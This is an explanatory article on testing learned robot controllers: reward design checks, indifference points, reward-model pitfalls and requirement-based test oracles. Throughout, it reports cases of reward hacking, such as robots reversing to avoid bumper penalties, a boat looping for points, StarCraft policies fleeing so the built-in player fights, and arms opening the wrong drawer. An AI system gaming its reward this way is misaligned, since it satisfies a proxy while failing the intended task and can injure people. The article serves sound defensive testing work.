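# Testing learned control systems for unintended behaviour

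## Why a high reward does not show that a controller works

Reinforcement learning produces a control program by trial and error. Engineers write a formula that scores the machine's behaviour, rather than specifying what it should do in each situation. A learning algorithm then tries out different actions, mostly in simulation, and adjusts the program to raise the score. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases of surprising machine behaviour, lists robot control, the navigation of high-altitude balloons and the control of plasma in fusion reactors among the method's successes.

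The reward is a proxy for what the engineers want, and a controller can earn a high reward by doing something else. In a machine that moves among people and furniture, that behaviour can hurt someone, so test engineers have to look for it.

### How a controller learns from a reward

*CRoSS* (2026), a suite of simulated robot tasks, includes one in which a small wheeled robot has to follow a line on the floor. The task's scoring is simple enough to check by hand. Training takes place in a simulator, a program that computes how the robot, its sensors and its surroundings would behave. The simulator places the robot on the line and produces the picture its camera would see. The trained controller, called the policy, maps what the robot observes to what it does next. In this task, it receives the picture and outputs a command to the wheels. Early in training, those commands are close to random.

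The simulator then works out where the robot would be a moment later, and the reward function, the formula that scores each step, gives that result a number. In *CRoSS* the number depends on where the left edge of the line falls in an image 100 pixels wide:

r = 1 − |(d − 50) / 50|

Here d is the horizontal position of the edge in pixels. An edge in the middle of the image (d = 50) earns 1, an edge halfway to the border (d = 75) earns 0.5, and an edge at the border earns 0. The reward also has a second term, for switching on the correct light, which does not matter here. The policy then receives the next picture and the cycle repeats. If the line drops out of view, the robot gets −1 and the run ends.

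One run of this kind, from a starting condition to an end condition, is an episode. The sum of its rewards, often with later rewards counted for slightly less, is the return. After each batch of episodes, the learning algorithm slightly adjusts the numbers inside the policy to make actions that led to high returns more likely, then runs another batch. Over many batches, the average return climbs and then levels off, and people often use this plateau to decide when to stop training. In *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (2026), for instance, training ran for slightly more iterations than the return took to level off.

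The reward is the only part of the loop that reflects what the engineers intended. The line-following formula has no term for progress, so a robot parked with the edge in the middle of the image would receive a reward of 1 at every step of the episode, unless its possible actions exclude standing still.

### Requirements and rewards

Engineers can test a conventional control program against the requirements it was written to meet. *Establishing Reliable Robot Behavior using Capability Analysis Tables* (2020) sets out the driving behaviour of a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, as a table in which each row pairs a set of conditions with an action. If the robot has been moving forward and hits an obstacle, one wheel spins forward and the other backward, so the robot turns. If it comes to a cliff, such as the top of a staircase, both wheels spin backward. A tester can check each row by creating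 its conditions and watching the wheels. If they keep turning forward when the robot is at the edge of a step, the program is wrong, and the tester knows which row it breaks.

A trained policy is usually a neural network, a large set of numbers whose combined effect nobody wrote down. The only specification used in its training was the reward function, so a tester who measures the return is checking that training raised the return. How well a high return shows that the robot does its job depends on how well the reward function captures that job.

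There is good reason to treat a reward formula as a guess. Researchers often write of a "true reward", an imaginary formula that would score exactly what the designers want. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) assumes that in practice nobody has direct access to this formula, so systems learn from an approximation, or proxy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) likewise treats hand-written rewards as often only proxies for the designer's intent. *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, a brief for policymakers from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists matching specification to intention as a key research challenge.

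How much guessing goes on is easiest to see in a real formula. *PPMC RL Training Algorithm* (2020) trains a robot to drive over rough terrain from one waypoint to the next, with this reward:

R = 12.5·V − Rv/100 − T/500 − Tr/18 + A/40

V is the robot's speed towards the waypoint. The three penalties are for driving backwards (Rv), using torque (T) and turning (Tr), and A is a small reward for avoiding failures that end an episode early, such as rolling over. The developers adjusted the constants, such as the weight of one five-hundredth on torque, until the behaviour looked right, rather than deriving them from a customer's requirements. The paper calls this tuning "probably the most time consuming part of setting up training".

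More recent work takes much the same approach. The coefficients for the guide dog in *Milo* were chosen by trial and error in simulation, based on whether the robot kept its forward speed with few collisions. *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026), which trains a robot to find its way through a maze, uses a penalty of 0.5 for touching a wall. It describes this figure as a compromise, because a much stronger penalty makes the robot avoid walls altogether and never learn to pass through gaps, while a much weaker one lets it slide along them. The same reward includes a bonus of 0.02 per step for moving forward, because the robot could otherwise avoid collisions by standing still. Terms like these address behaviour that the developers had seen or could foresee, so they do not protect against behaviour that nobody thought of.

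### Two robots that drove backwards

In one of the older cases, from *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew (2004) ran a standard learning algorithm called Sarsa on board a Lego robot and gave it two tasks, with differing results. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of such cases that credits Vamplew for this one, describes the path-following task. The robot could turn left, turn right or move forward, and it earned reward for staying on the track. It learned to travel in reverse along a straight section, by alternating left and right turns, instead of following the path forward around a curve.

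The reward explains this well enough. The designer wanted the robot to move along the path but rewarded it for being on the path. The robot therefore gets the same reward on a straight as on a bend, and a bend is where a line follower is most likely to lose the line.

The robot managed to reverse even though "reverse" was not on its list of actions. Presumably each turn rolled a wheel backward, so a left and a right turn in succession moved the robot back a short distance. The learning took place on the physical robot, so a flaw in a simulator could not have caused the behaviour.

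Some later designers have included safeguards against backward travel in training. *PPMC RL Training Algorithm* penalises driving backwards, and *Autonomous Control of a Line Follower Robot Using a Q-Learning Controller* (2020) ends an episode if the robot turns and follows the track in the opposite direction. As worded, the second rule may not catch a robot that backs up without turning, as Vamplew's did.

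In a better-known story from *Specification Gaming Examples*, a Twitter user called Custard Smingleigh connected a neural network to a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, with a reward that encouraged speed and discouraged hitting the bumper sensors. The Roomba learned to drive backwards, "because there are no bumpers on the back". This is an anecdote, as the list gives the tweet as the original source and cites no paper, training log or video. The mechanism is plausible, and Vamplew's robot did something similar, but we cannot tell from it how often such things happen or exactly what the reward was.

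### Reward hacking

Earning a high return through behaviour the designers did not want is called reward hacking, or specification gaming. The policy is doing what training selected it to do, so this is not a malfunction. Dharna and colleagues describe such a system as often "optimizing the objective exactly as specified". Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, attribute the behaviour to the task description rather than the learning algorithm. They add that a stronger algorithm can make the problem worse, since it may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would have missed.

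When a controller earns its reward through unintended behaviour, a tester does not see the usual signs of a fault. No component fails, and the return may be excellent. Dharna and colleagues retell the example of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which researchers used the game's own score as the reward. The trained boat found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but it still scored 20 percent higher on average than human players.

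Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the idea into mathematics. Write J(π) for the average return of a policy π. A proxy reward and a true reward are "hackable" if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

In words, moving from π to π′ improves the score but makes the real result worse. The paper's example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms. A robot that cleans only the attic then scores 1 on the proxy, while one that cleans only the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, despite doing twice as much of what the owner wanted. Omitting a room from the proxy does not always cause this problem. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom and ignores only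 the kitchen, no change of policy improves the proxy score while making the real result worse.

That safe case depends on having only a few policies to choose from. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the choice includes every policy, even those that act partly at random, two reward functions are always hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them treats all policies as equal. Almost any imperfect reward is therefore hackable in principle. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that hackability alone does not show whether the trained policy will do good or harm, and Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is conservative. For practical evidence, they cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), who deliberately built faulty rewards in nine settings and found that training led to reward hacking in five.

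Skalse and colleagues note that in some of those experiments, the proxy and the true reward rose together at first, but then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising. An engineer who watches only the proxy return sees it rise smoothly even as the controller stops being useful.

*Correlated Proxies* offers an explanation for why a proxy reward and the true reward diverge. A proxy looks sound because it correlates with the true reward over some ordinary range of behaviour, but hard optimisation can push the policy outside that range. When a line follower drives forward, time spent on the track correlates with distance covered. The correlation breaks down once the robot starts reversing along a straight, which the designer probably never imagined when writing the reward.

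Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues about early experiments with the combat game StarCraft II, in which the rewards were going up and the team thought that training was going to plan. When they looked at the behaviour, they found that the policies had learned to run out of the area in which they had control, at which point the game's built-in player took over and fought the battle for them. The fault was in the software around the reward, which was itself reasonable enough.

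### Four causes of unwanted behaviour

A wrong reward is therefore only one cause of unintended behaviour in a trained controller, and test engineers need names for four such causes.

- Wrong reward: the formula pays for something other than the job, as it did for the Lego robot.
- Faulty simulator: the policy relies on something that the simulated world permits and the real one does not, like the simulated walker in Krakovna and colleagues that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.
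- Incomplete learning: training has settled on a policy that falls short even by its own reward, which Skalse and colleagues describe as a well-known problem.
- A rule that fails in new conditions: the policy has picked up something that worked throughout training and stops working elsewhere, a failure whose best-studied form goes by the name of goal misgeneralisation.

Dharna and colleagues count both exploits of the reward and exploits of the simulator as reward hacking. They call the boundary between the two fuzzy because the reward and the environment together define the task. The other two causes can produce failures without a loophole. Each cause needs a different repair, so an engineer who finds a failure also has to identify its cause.

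### An example robot

An invented robot, patterned on the vacuum-cleaner anecdote, makes it possible to follow these problems with actual numbers. It is purely an illustration. The robot runs on wheels and has a top speed of 0.5 metres per second, forward or in reverse. It has a bumper with a contact sensor at the front and nothing at the back. Its imaginary designers want it to move briskly about a furnished room without running into things, and they give it this reward at each step:

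r = |v| − 5c

Here v is the robot's velocity in metres per second, positive for forward and negative for reverse. The formula uses the absolute value of v, so direction makes no difference. The number of front-bumper contacts during the step is c. The designers reward speed because they want the robot to move, and they penalise every contact the robot can detect because they do not want collisions. An engineer can work out what this formula rewards before training begins by calculating the reward for a few imagined drives on paper.

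## Checking the reward function before training

Scoring an imagined drive of the example robot takes a few lines of arithmetic. If each step lasts one second and collisions do not slow the robot, a robot moving at 0.3 metres per second covers 0.3 metres and earns 0.3 per step. Its return is therefore the distance it drives in metres, minus five for every contact on the front bumper.

The table gives the returns for three imagined 60-second drives. In the last one, the robot backs into furniture six times, but the contact count stays at zero because the robot has no rear sensor.

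| Drive | Distance | Contacts the robot registers | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, forward at 0.3 m/s | 18 m | 0 | 18 |
| Fast, forward at 0.5 m/s | 30 m | 4 | 30 − 20 = 10 |
| Fast, in reverse at 0.5 m/s | 30 m | 0 | 30 |

The designers would presumably rank the careful drive first and the reversing drive last, but the formula gives the reversing drive the highest return, 12 points above the careful one. If training works well, it will push the policy towards reversing.

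### Rewarding outcomes and rewarding methods

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, developed eight "sanity checks" of this kind and applied them to the reward functions in 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They examined ten of these closely, mostly by writing to the researchers for missing details. The publications date from 2017 to 2020, so the survey shows how researchers wrote driving rewards then and is only weak evidence about current practice.

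One check is whether the reward function includes reward shaping, which means adding reward for behaviour that ought to lead to the desired outcome, on top of any reward for the outcome itself. Designers reasonably do this because a car rewarded only on arrival almost never arrives early in training, so it gets almost no guidance. But the added terms are rules of thumb about driving, which can be wrong in particular situations. Knox and colleagues advise designers to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them".

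By one count, 13 of 19 publications on learned driving shaped the reward. Some rewarded overtaking or keeping away from other vehicles, and others penalised leaving the centre of the lane, changing lanes or steering anything but straight. A penalty for changing lanes also penalises a car for moving over to give an erratic pedestrian more room. In one publication, on a racing game, the developers noted that their car did not take the best path, partly because the reward encouraged it to always stay in the centre of the track.

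The example robot's speed term is shaping too, because speed is only a means of getting around the room. In a fourth imagined drive, the robot circles at full speed on a clear patch of floor for 60 seconds. It touches nothing and receives a reward of 30 without getting around the room.

Some kinds of shaping come with a guarantee. The best known, which dates from 1999, adds a term built from a "potential" Φ, a score that the designer assigns to each situation:

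r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s and s′ are the situations before and after the step, and γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for slightly less. For a delivery robot, Φ might be minus the distance to the destination, so that a step closer adds reward and a step away subtracts about the same amount. Ignoring the discount, the added terms over a whole drive sum to Φ at the end minus Φ at the start. A robot that drives in a circle therefore gains nothing from them, whereas it could collect a plain bonus for "getting closer" on every lap.

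*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proves that in runs of unlimited length, this kind of shaping preserves the ranking of all runs that share the same starting conditions. When the starting conditions differ, it can reverse the ranking. None of the eight shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues examined closely came with an argument of this sort, or even a clear statement of which terms were for shaping.

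### Comparing a crash with staying parked

It is often easier to agree on which of two drives is better than to score either one. If nearly everyone would prefer drive A to drive B, the reward function should give A the higher return, and a single pair for which it does not reveals a flaw. Knox and colleagues compared a drive in which the car does well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked, a choice that leaves little room for dispute. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine gave the drive that ended in a crash the higher return.

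Knox and colleagues list the ten formulas in an appendix to their preprint, so readers can check these calculations. The reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives one point for each metre of progress along the route and deducts at most 0.00002 for collision damage. A car that crashes halfway along a one-kilometre route therefore scores about 500 points, while a car that stays parked scores none. Another reward gives up to 5 points for every tenth of a second of driving and deducts 10 for a collision, so a car travelling at the highest-scoring speed regains the lost points in two-tenths of a second.

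A reward that fails this check can still produce a car that doesn't crash. Under the CARLA formula, a completed one-kilometre drive earns about 1,000 points, so a policy that can finish the route gets a higher return by finishing it. The flaw matters for a policy that cannot drive safely, because it gets a higher return by setting off than by staying where it is.

### Indifference points

The comparison with a parked car does not show how much risk a reward allows. For that, Knox and colleagues borrow the idea of an indifference point from utility theory. Suppose that a car that sets off either completes its route, with probability p, or crashes halfway. The indifference point is the value of p at which setting off and staying parked have the same average return:

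G(idle) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

Suppose a car earns a reward of 0 for staying parked, 100 for completing a route and −50 for crashing. If p is the probability that it completes the route, and every other trip ends in a crash, the average return from setting off is 100p − 50(1 − p). This equals 0 when p is 1/3, so setting off has a higher average return than staying parked as long as the car completes more than one trip in three.

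The result is easier to judge as a distance. At p = 1/3, the car crashes twice for every route it completes, which is half a completed route per crash. It also drives half a route on the trip that ends in the crash. In general,

distance per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

which here comes to exactly one route length. A car that crashes once for every route length it drives scores as well under this reward as one that never leaves the garage.

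The two surveyed rewards that passed the parked-car comparison do badly on this measure. One, for a car crossing a road junction, gives +1 for reaching the far side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. A car that never moves reaches the 20-second time limit with a return of −1. If a crossing takes, say, five seconds, a success has a return of 0.75 and a crash halfway has a return of about −10.1, so the indifference point is about 0.84. Setting off is then better than waiting as long as fewer than about one crossing in six ends in a crash.

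For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far American drivers travel per police-reported collision. Their figures include a rough one for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17. None of the nine reward functions demanded safer driving than that. Even under the most cautious of them, driving would score better than staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. (One of the nine is the reward for the racing game, to which real-world safety standards hardly apply.)

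The example robot's reward gives one point per metre driven and deducts five points per contact. A robot that bumps into something once every five metres therefore scores the same as one that stands still, and a robot that bumps into things less often scores higher.

### The objection that a realistic penalty stops all movement

The obvious fix is a larger penalty. In the example with returns of 0 and 100, putting the indifference point at one crash per 10,000 route lengths would require a reward of about −1,000,000 for a crash instead of −50. Many people who train policies would object that such a reward teaches the policy never to move. Early in training the policy crashes constantly, and the learning algorithm correctly finds that standing still gives the best return available. The policy may then keep standing still, because a robot that never moves gets no practice. The developers of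 the maze-walking robot described earlier kept their wall penalty low for a similar reason.

Suppose the example robot, before training, hits something every two metres. With a penalty of 5 per collision, it loses a net 1.5 points per metre and would score higher by staying parked. With a penalty of 1,000, driving raises the score only if the robot covers more than a kilometre between collisions, which no untrained policy will manage in a furnished room.

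Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they argue that it is a problem with the training method and should not require changing the task definition. They suggest starting from a policy that can already drive reasonably well, or treating leniency as a temporary form of shaping. In the second approach, the designers set the true crash penalty at a level that people would accept on a real road, begin training with a much smaller penalty, and raise it to the true value as the policy improves. They add that no single lenient penalty suits the whole of training, because its effect depends on how well the policy currently drives.

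This seems right in principle, but Knox and colleagues list an experimental demonstration as future work. An engineer checking a reward on paper should therefore calculate the indifference point from the final penalty, and training has to continue at that penalty long enough to affect the policy.

### Missing and redundant terms

If a reward function leaves out something people care about, changes in that thing alone don't affect the reward. Knox and colleagues listed what matters in a car journey, including progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car. They judged, subjectively by their own account, that all ten of the reward functions they examined closely lacked at least one item. A reward for progress that ignores the passengers, for instance, does not discourage violent acceleration.

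*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems that write and revise reward functions automatically. In one of its simulated tasks, a robot scratches an itch on a patient's arm. A trained policy scored well on the reward supplied with the task, even though it pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. It scored poorly on a separate reward that reflects human preferences.

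For the example robot, the missing term is easy to find by looking at the table of drives and asking what the designers dislike about the reversing one. If the simulator counts contacts on every side of the robot, the six collisions subtract 30 points and the three returns become 18, 10 and 0, the order the designers want. But the circling drive still has a return of 30. To fix that, the designers would also have to reward the robot for reaching new parts of the room, or replace the speed term.

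Adding terms to a reward function can also cause problems, because two terms may measure the same thing. Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs. Both cover damage to the car, so the reward function penalizes that damage twice but injury to a pedestrian only once. They treat such overlap as a warning sign, not as proof of an error.

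### Tuning by trial and error

Most reward functions are designed by trial and error rather than by calculations like these. Researchers behind eight of the publications told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. In all eight cases, they wrote down a weighted sum, trained a policy, watched what it did, then adjusted the weights and retrained until the behaviour looked acceptable. The developers of the rough-terrain robot and the guide dog chose their constants the same way.

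Adjusting a reward by trial and error can help. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving rewards, and they suspect that this process had already removed them. But the resulting reward is tuned to one learning algorithm, one set of training options and one length of training. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) confirmed in experiments that a reward can be overfitted in this way to the algorithm and its settings. If another team reuses the formula with a different algorithm, or trains for longer, the earlier tuning may no longer offer any protection.

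Booth and colleagues also watched experts design rewards, and found that the experts typically judged how good each action was in each situation separately. This leads to mistakes because training maximises the sum of rewards over a whole episode. The example robot's formula looks sensible at each step, and the fault appears only when someone adds up the rewards over a whole drive.

Knox and colleagues see two legitimate uses for trial and error in reward design. Designers may freely tune shaping terms that are kept separate from the true reward, and they may change the true reward after watching a policy if they have learned something from its behaviour about what people want from the task. To diagnose odd behaviour in a trained policy, Knox and colleagues also suggest comparing the return of that run with the return of the same run minimally altered to remove the oddity.

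Their last check is whether the written description of the task is complete. Only one of the ten publications fully reported the reward function, the discount factor, the conditions that end an episode and the duration of a time step. The duration of a step can change which drive earns more reward. If a colleague reuses the example robot's formula in a simulator with steps of a tenth of a second, the robot collects its speed reward ten times as often, while each contact still subtracts 5. The careful drive, with no collisions, then earns 180, and the fast forward drive, with four, earns 300 − 20 = 280.

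### Scoring a reward against a human ranking

The checks described so far mostly give a yes or no for each pair of drives. Muslimani and colleagues turned the comparison into a score, which they call the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks a set of runs, and the engineer ranks the same runs by return. If P is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree, Q is the number on which they disagree and there are no ties, the score is

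(P − Q) / (P + Q)

A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means that one ranking is the reverse of the other. For the three drives in the table, both rankings place the careful drive above the fast forward one, but they differ on both pairs that involve reversing, so the score is (1 − 2)/3, or about −0.33. Unlike some earlier measures, the score does not require a known "true" reward.

The paper's example is a car that earns 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that crashes on one trip in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above parking. Most people would rather stay parked. The reward function disagrees with people on only this one of the six pairs, so its score is 0.67, which looks respectable. The formula weights every pair equally, even one where a wrong ranking could get someone killed, so an engineer should read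 the list of disagreements as well as the score.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the score by asking 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning to choose between pairs of reward functions for a small grid game about finding food and water. Given only the formulas, they picked the reward that produced better policies 65 percent of the time, which rose to 93 percent with the score. In this game, ranking 12 runs gave much the same scores as ranking 1,200. The ranking came from the game's own performance measure, which stood in for a human expert, so the results may not carry over to a robot whose owner judges runs less consistently. A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), applies the score to tuning rewards and to learning them from preferences.

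### Rewards written by language models

Since about 2023, researchers have increasingly had large language models write the reward code. These rewards often do much better than human-written ones on benchmarks, but they fail in familiar ways. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) examined the rewards that two such systems, Eureka and URDP, produced for 20 tasks in which a simulated robot hand manipulates objects. For 10.4 percent of Eureka's rewards and 4.7 percent of URDP's, the policy reached a high return while failing the task. The paper proposes a competing method, and these failures strengthen the case for it.

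Even a detailed description of the task does not reliably lead a language model to write a suitable reward function. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) asked a language model to write rewards for three simulated problems, one of which was controlling automated cars on a highway. They used Muslimani and colleagues' coefficient to measure how well the rewards agreed with an existing reference reward for each problem. With very detailed descriptions of the goal, the score was 1.00 when the goal was only to maximise average speed, but 0.17 when it was to trade speed against a safe distance between vehicles.

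Their alternative resembles the table of three drives. A language model proposes a few measurable quantities, such as average speed or the number of contacts. The method generates pairs of hypothetical runs by choosing totals for each quantity, a person or another model picks the better run in each pair, and the method calculates weights that fit those choices. This requires no simulator or robot, but some of the hypothetical runs may be physically impossible. With the same detailed descriptions and a language model choosing between the runs, the method raised the score for an insulin-dosing problem from 0.21 to 0.84. It raised the score for the trade-off between speed and distance only from 0.17 to 0.20, which is within the margin of error and discouraging for anyone hoping to automate the reward for a moving machine.

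Some automated systems now include a form of the ordering check. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes one called CARD, which keeps runs from earlier rounds. Before using computing time on training, CARD tests whether a newly written reward ranks the successful runs above the failures.

The same paper shows how an engineer can test a reward by writing a bad policy by hand. On two simulated humanoid tasks, walking and crawling, the learned policies that scored well moved in ways that human raters judged unnatural. To rule out a quirk of the learning algorithm, the researchers scripted two policies, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much reward as the high-scoring learned policies, so the problem was the reward. A tester can do the same for any unwanted behaviour, but only if they have thought of it.

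### Rewards learned from images

The checks on paper require a formula. Many robot developers now use a reward model instead, a neural network that takes camera images of a robot at work and the robot's instruction as input and outputs a score. Nobody can calculate by hand the score such a network will give an imagined drive. Developers usually take the model to be working if it scores successful runs above failed ones and the robot succeeds more often as training goes on.

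*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that both signs can be present while the policy learns to do the wrong thing. In the main experiment, a simulated robot arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. A run is a wrong-object failure if the middle drawer does not open far enough and the robot pulls the upper drawer open instead. The researchers further trained a policy that had learned from demonstrations, using scores from a reward model called Robometer, which estimates the probability of success from eight images of each run. As a control, they trained the same initial policy on the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. They judged both sets of policies by outcomes from the simulator, so the evaluation did not depend on the reward model.

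Over five training runs with Robometer, the success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2 percent, and wrong-object failures rose by 10.9 points from 14.1 percent. In the control runs, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.6, a change too small to distinguish from chance. A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, gave a similar result.

The effect carried over to a physical robot. Luo and colleagues ran the policies on a Franka Research 3 arm, with 120 trials for the initial policy and 120 for each type of training. The initial policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 percent of trials. This rose to 24.2 percent after training with Robometer and 10.0 percent after the control training. Success also rose, to 17.5 percent with Robometer and 20.0 percent with the control. The 14.2-point gap in wrong-drawer rates between the two types of training is uncertain, with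 a range of about 4 to 25 points, but it is in the same direction as in simulation.

Most of the initial policy's failed runs accomplished very little, and Robometer gave them low scores. But opening the wrong drawer looks like progress, so Robometer scored those runs at 0.61 on average, compared with 0.64 for successes and 0.32 for all runs. A randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85 percent of the time, but only 54 percent of the time when the failure involved the wrong object, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. This weakness doesn't show in the overall figure because five-sixths of the failures were runs that accomplished little, which are easy to tell from successes.

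A standard result about training shows what follows. Suppose that training maximises the score but also penalises the policy for drifting away from its initial behaviour, with a strength β. The best policy then produces each run τ with a probability proportional to

π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β)

where π₀(τ) is the probability of that run under the initial policy and r(τ) is its score. Runs with high scores become more common at the expense of runs with low ones. When β is large, so that the policy changes only a little, a type of outcome becomes more frequent exactly when its average score is above the average for all runs. Successes and wrong-object failures are both above 0.32, so both increase. The reward model does not have to prefer the wrong drawer for this to happen.

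All of these averages come from the initial policy, so an engineer can calculate them before training. Luo and colleagues propose the following check:

1. Run the initial policy once on the evaluation scenarios.
2. Label each run as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every run with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward model if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the runs they could replace.

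In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure could replace any other run, so the comparison for these failures is the overall average. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block with another cube nearby, and the initial policy chose between the cubes by position. Picking the wrong cube meant not picking the right one, so the comparison for those failures is the successful stacks.

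Luo and colleagues applied the check to nine sets of training runs, and it gave the right answer in all of them. They made seven of the predictions before training. In the stacking task, they predicted trouble in one of three arrangements of the cubes. Wrong-object stacks rose from 20 to 69 percent in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two. The check took 120 to 512 runs of the robot, compared with 5,040 for a single round of training.

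That is good evidence for two tasks and one kind of mistake. The main limitation is that somebody must first think to label opening the wrong drawer as a separate kind of failure. Without that label, these runs would be grouped with the other failures, and the group's average would look fine. The labels also have to come from a source other than the reward model, such as the simulator's record of object positions or a person watching the videos.

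When the check fails, gentler training only slows the problem down. Luo and colleagues repaired the reward by changing the images that Robometer scored. After each simulated run, they returned every object that the instruction did not mention to its starting position and rendered the images again. A robot that had opened the upper drawer then appeared to have done nothing, and its score dropped. On the physical arm, policies trained this way succeeded in 18.3 percent of trials and opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 percent, close to the results of the control training. A simpler rule, giving no reward whenever an unmentioned object moved, failed on the drawer task because successful runs also nudged the other drawers.

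## Writing pass and fail criteria that do not depend on the reward

A test based on the return repeats any mistake in the reward function. Suppose the example robot is trained on the original reward and learns to reverse around the room. Its designers set the pass mark at a return of 15, a little below the 18 that the careful drive earns. The reversing drive earns 30 and passes, even though the robot backs into furniture six times.

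A test oracle is whatever decides whether a run passed, such as a rule, a measurement, a comparison or a person. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formal definition. A test case x consists of a starting state and a key that fixes every random number in the simulator, so that testers can repeat the run exactly. Running the policy π on x produces a trajectory, which is a record of each state, action and reward. The oracle O applies a failure criterion TC to that record, and the result is 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure:

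O(x, π) = TC(exec(x, π))

The criterion can use any part of the record, and it can ignore the rewards.

Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, distinguish two kinds of fault. A run has a functional fault if it reaches a state that breaks a requirement, whatever its reward. It has a reward fault if its total reward falls below a threshold. In their example, a car on a highway gains a point for each time step above 60 miles per hour and loses one for each step below. A car that cruises safely at 25 has a reward fault, while one that stays above 60 for almost the full ten seconds and then hits something has a functional fault despite a nearly perfect score. Zolfagharian and colleagues add that penalizing unsafe actions does not remove the problem, because an unsafe run's total reward may still be acceptable.

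Functional faults are easy to find only if someone can say what the correct behaviour is. A tester can check a payroll program by working out a few salaries by hand, but a wheeled robot can cross a furnished room in many acceptable ways, and the tester has no list of correct wheel commands to check against. Software testers call this difficulty the oracle problem.

Many testing methods require the tester to define failure. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that supports several types of test for trained policies. In search-based testing, an algorithm looks for starting conditions in which the policy fails. In adversarial testing, the tester falsifies what the policy observes, for instance by making a landing spacecraft appear higher than it is. The tool can also log every step for later analysis. In the tool's spacecraft demonstration, the researchers had to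 define failure themselves, as crashing or leaving the visible area. Gimitest also supports metamorphic testing, which instead determines whether a policy passes by comparing related runs.

### Written requirements with a margin

The most direct oracle is a written requirement, but a useful one takes care to write. Engineers at the Toyota Research Institute of North America point out in slides that "never crash" is not a sufficient requirement for a car, and ask "unless what?" A car waiting at a red light cannot prevent another driver from running into it. The requirement has to include its exceptions, and often its timing.

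Signal temporal logic is a notation for requirements on measurements that change over time. The slides credit it to Maler and Nickovic (2004). Its main building blocks are:

- "Always A" holds if A is true at every moment of a stated period.
- "Eventually A" holds if A is true at one or more moments of the period.
- "A until B" holds if B becomes true at some moment in the period and A is true at every moment before that.

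With "until", for example, an engineer can require the robot to stay away from all objects until it reaches its charging dock.

A run can satisfy a requirement easily or barely, and the robustness value measures the difference. For "always keep the distance D above d", the value is the smallest margin at any time in the run:

ρ = minimum over t of (D(t) − d)

Suppose the example robot must stay more than 0.2 metres from the furniture, and its distance readings are 0.9, 0.4, 0.15 and 0.5 metres. Subtracting 0.2 from each gives margins of 0.7, 0.2, −0.05 and 0.3. The minimum is −0.05, so the run fails by 5 centimetres. The average margin, about 0.29 metres, would have hidden the failure.

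For "eventually", the value is the maximum over time. *Logic-based Resilience Computation of Power Systems Against Frequency Requirements* (2025) uses this definition in applying the logic to electricity grids. If the same four readings were distances to the charging dock, and the robot had to come within 0.2 metres of it at some point, the margins would be 0.2 − D. The largest would be 0.05 metres, so the run would pass by 5 centimetres.

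A positive value means a pass and a negative value a failure. *Optimizing Demonstrated Robot Manipulation Skills for Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022), which applies the measure to robot movements, notes that the closer the value is to zero, the smaller the change that would reverse the result. If the robot's distance sensor can be wrong by 10 centimetres, a value of −0.05 does not establish whether the robot came too close. The value can also guide an automated search towards failures. Engineers can calculate it with tools such as *RTAMT* (2020), which works on recorded or live signals.

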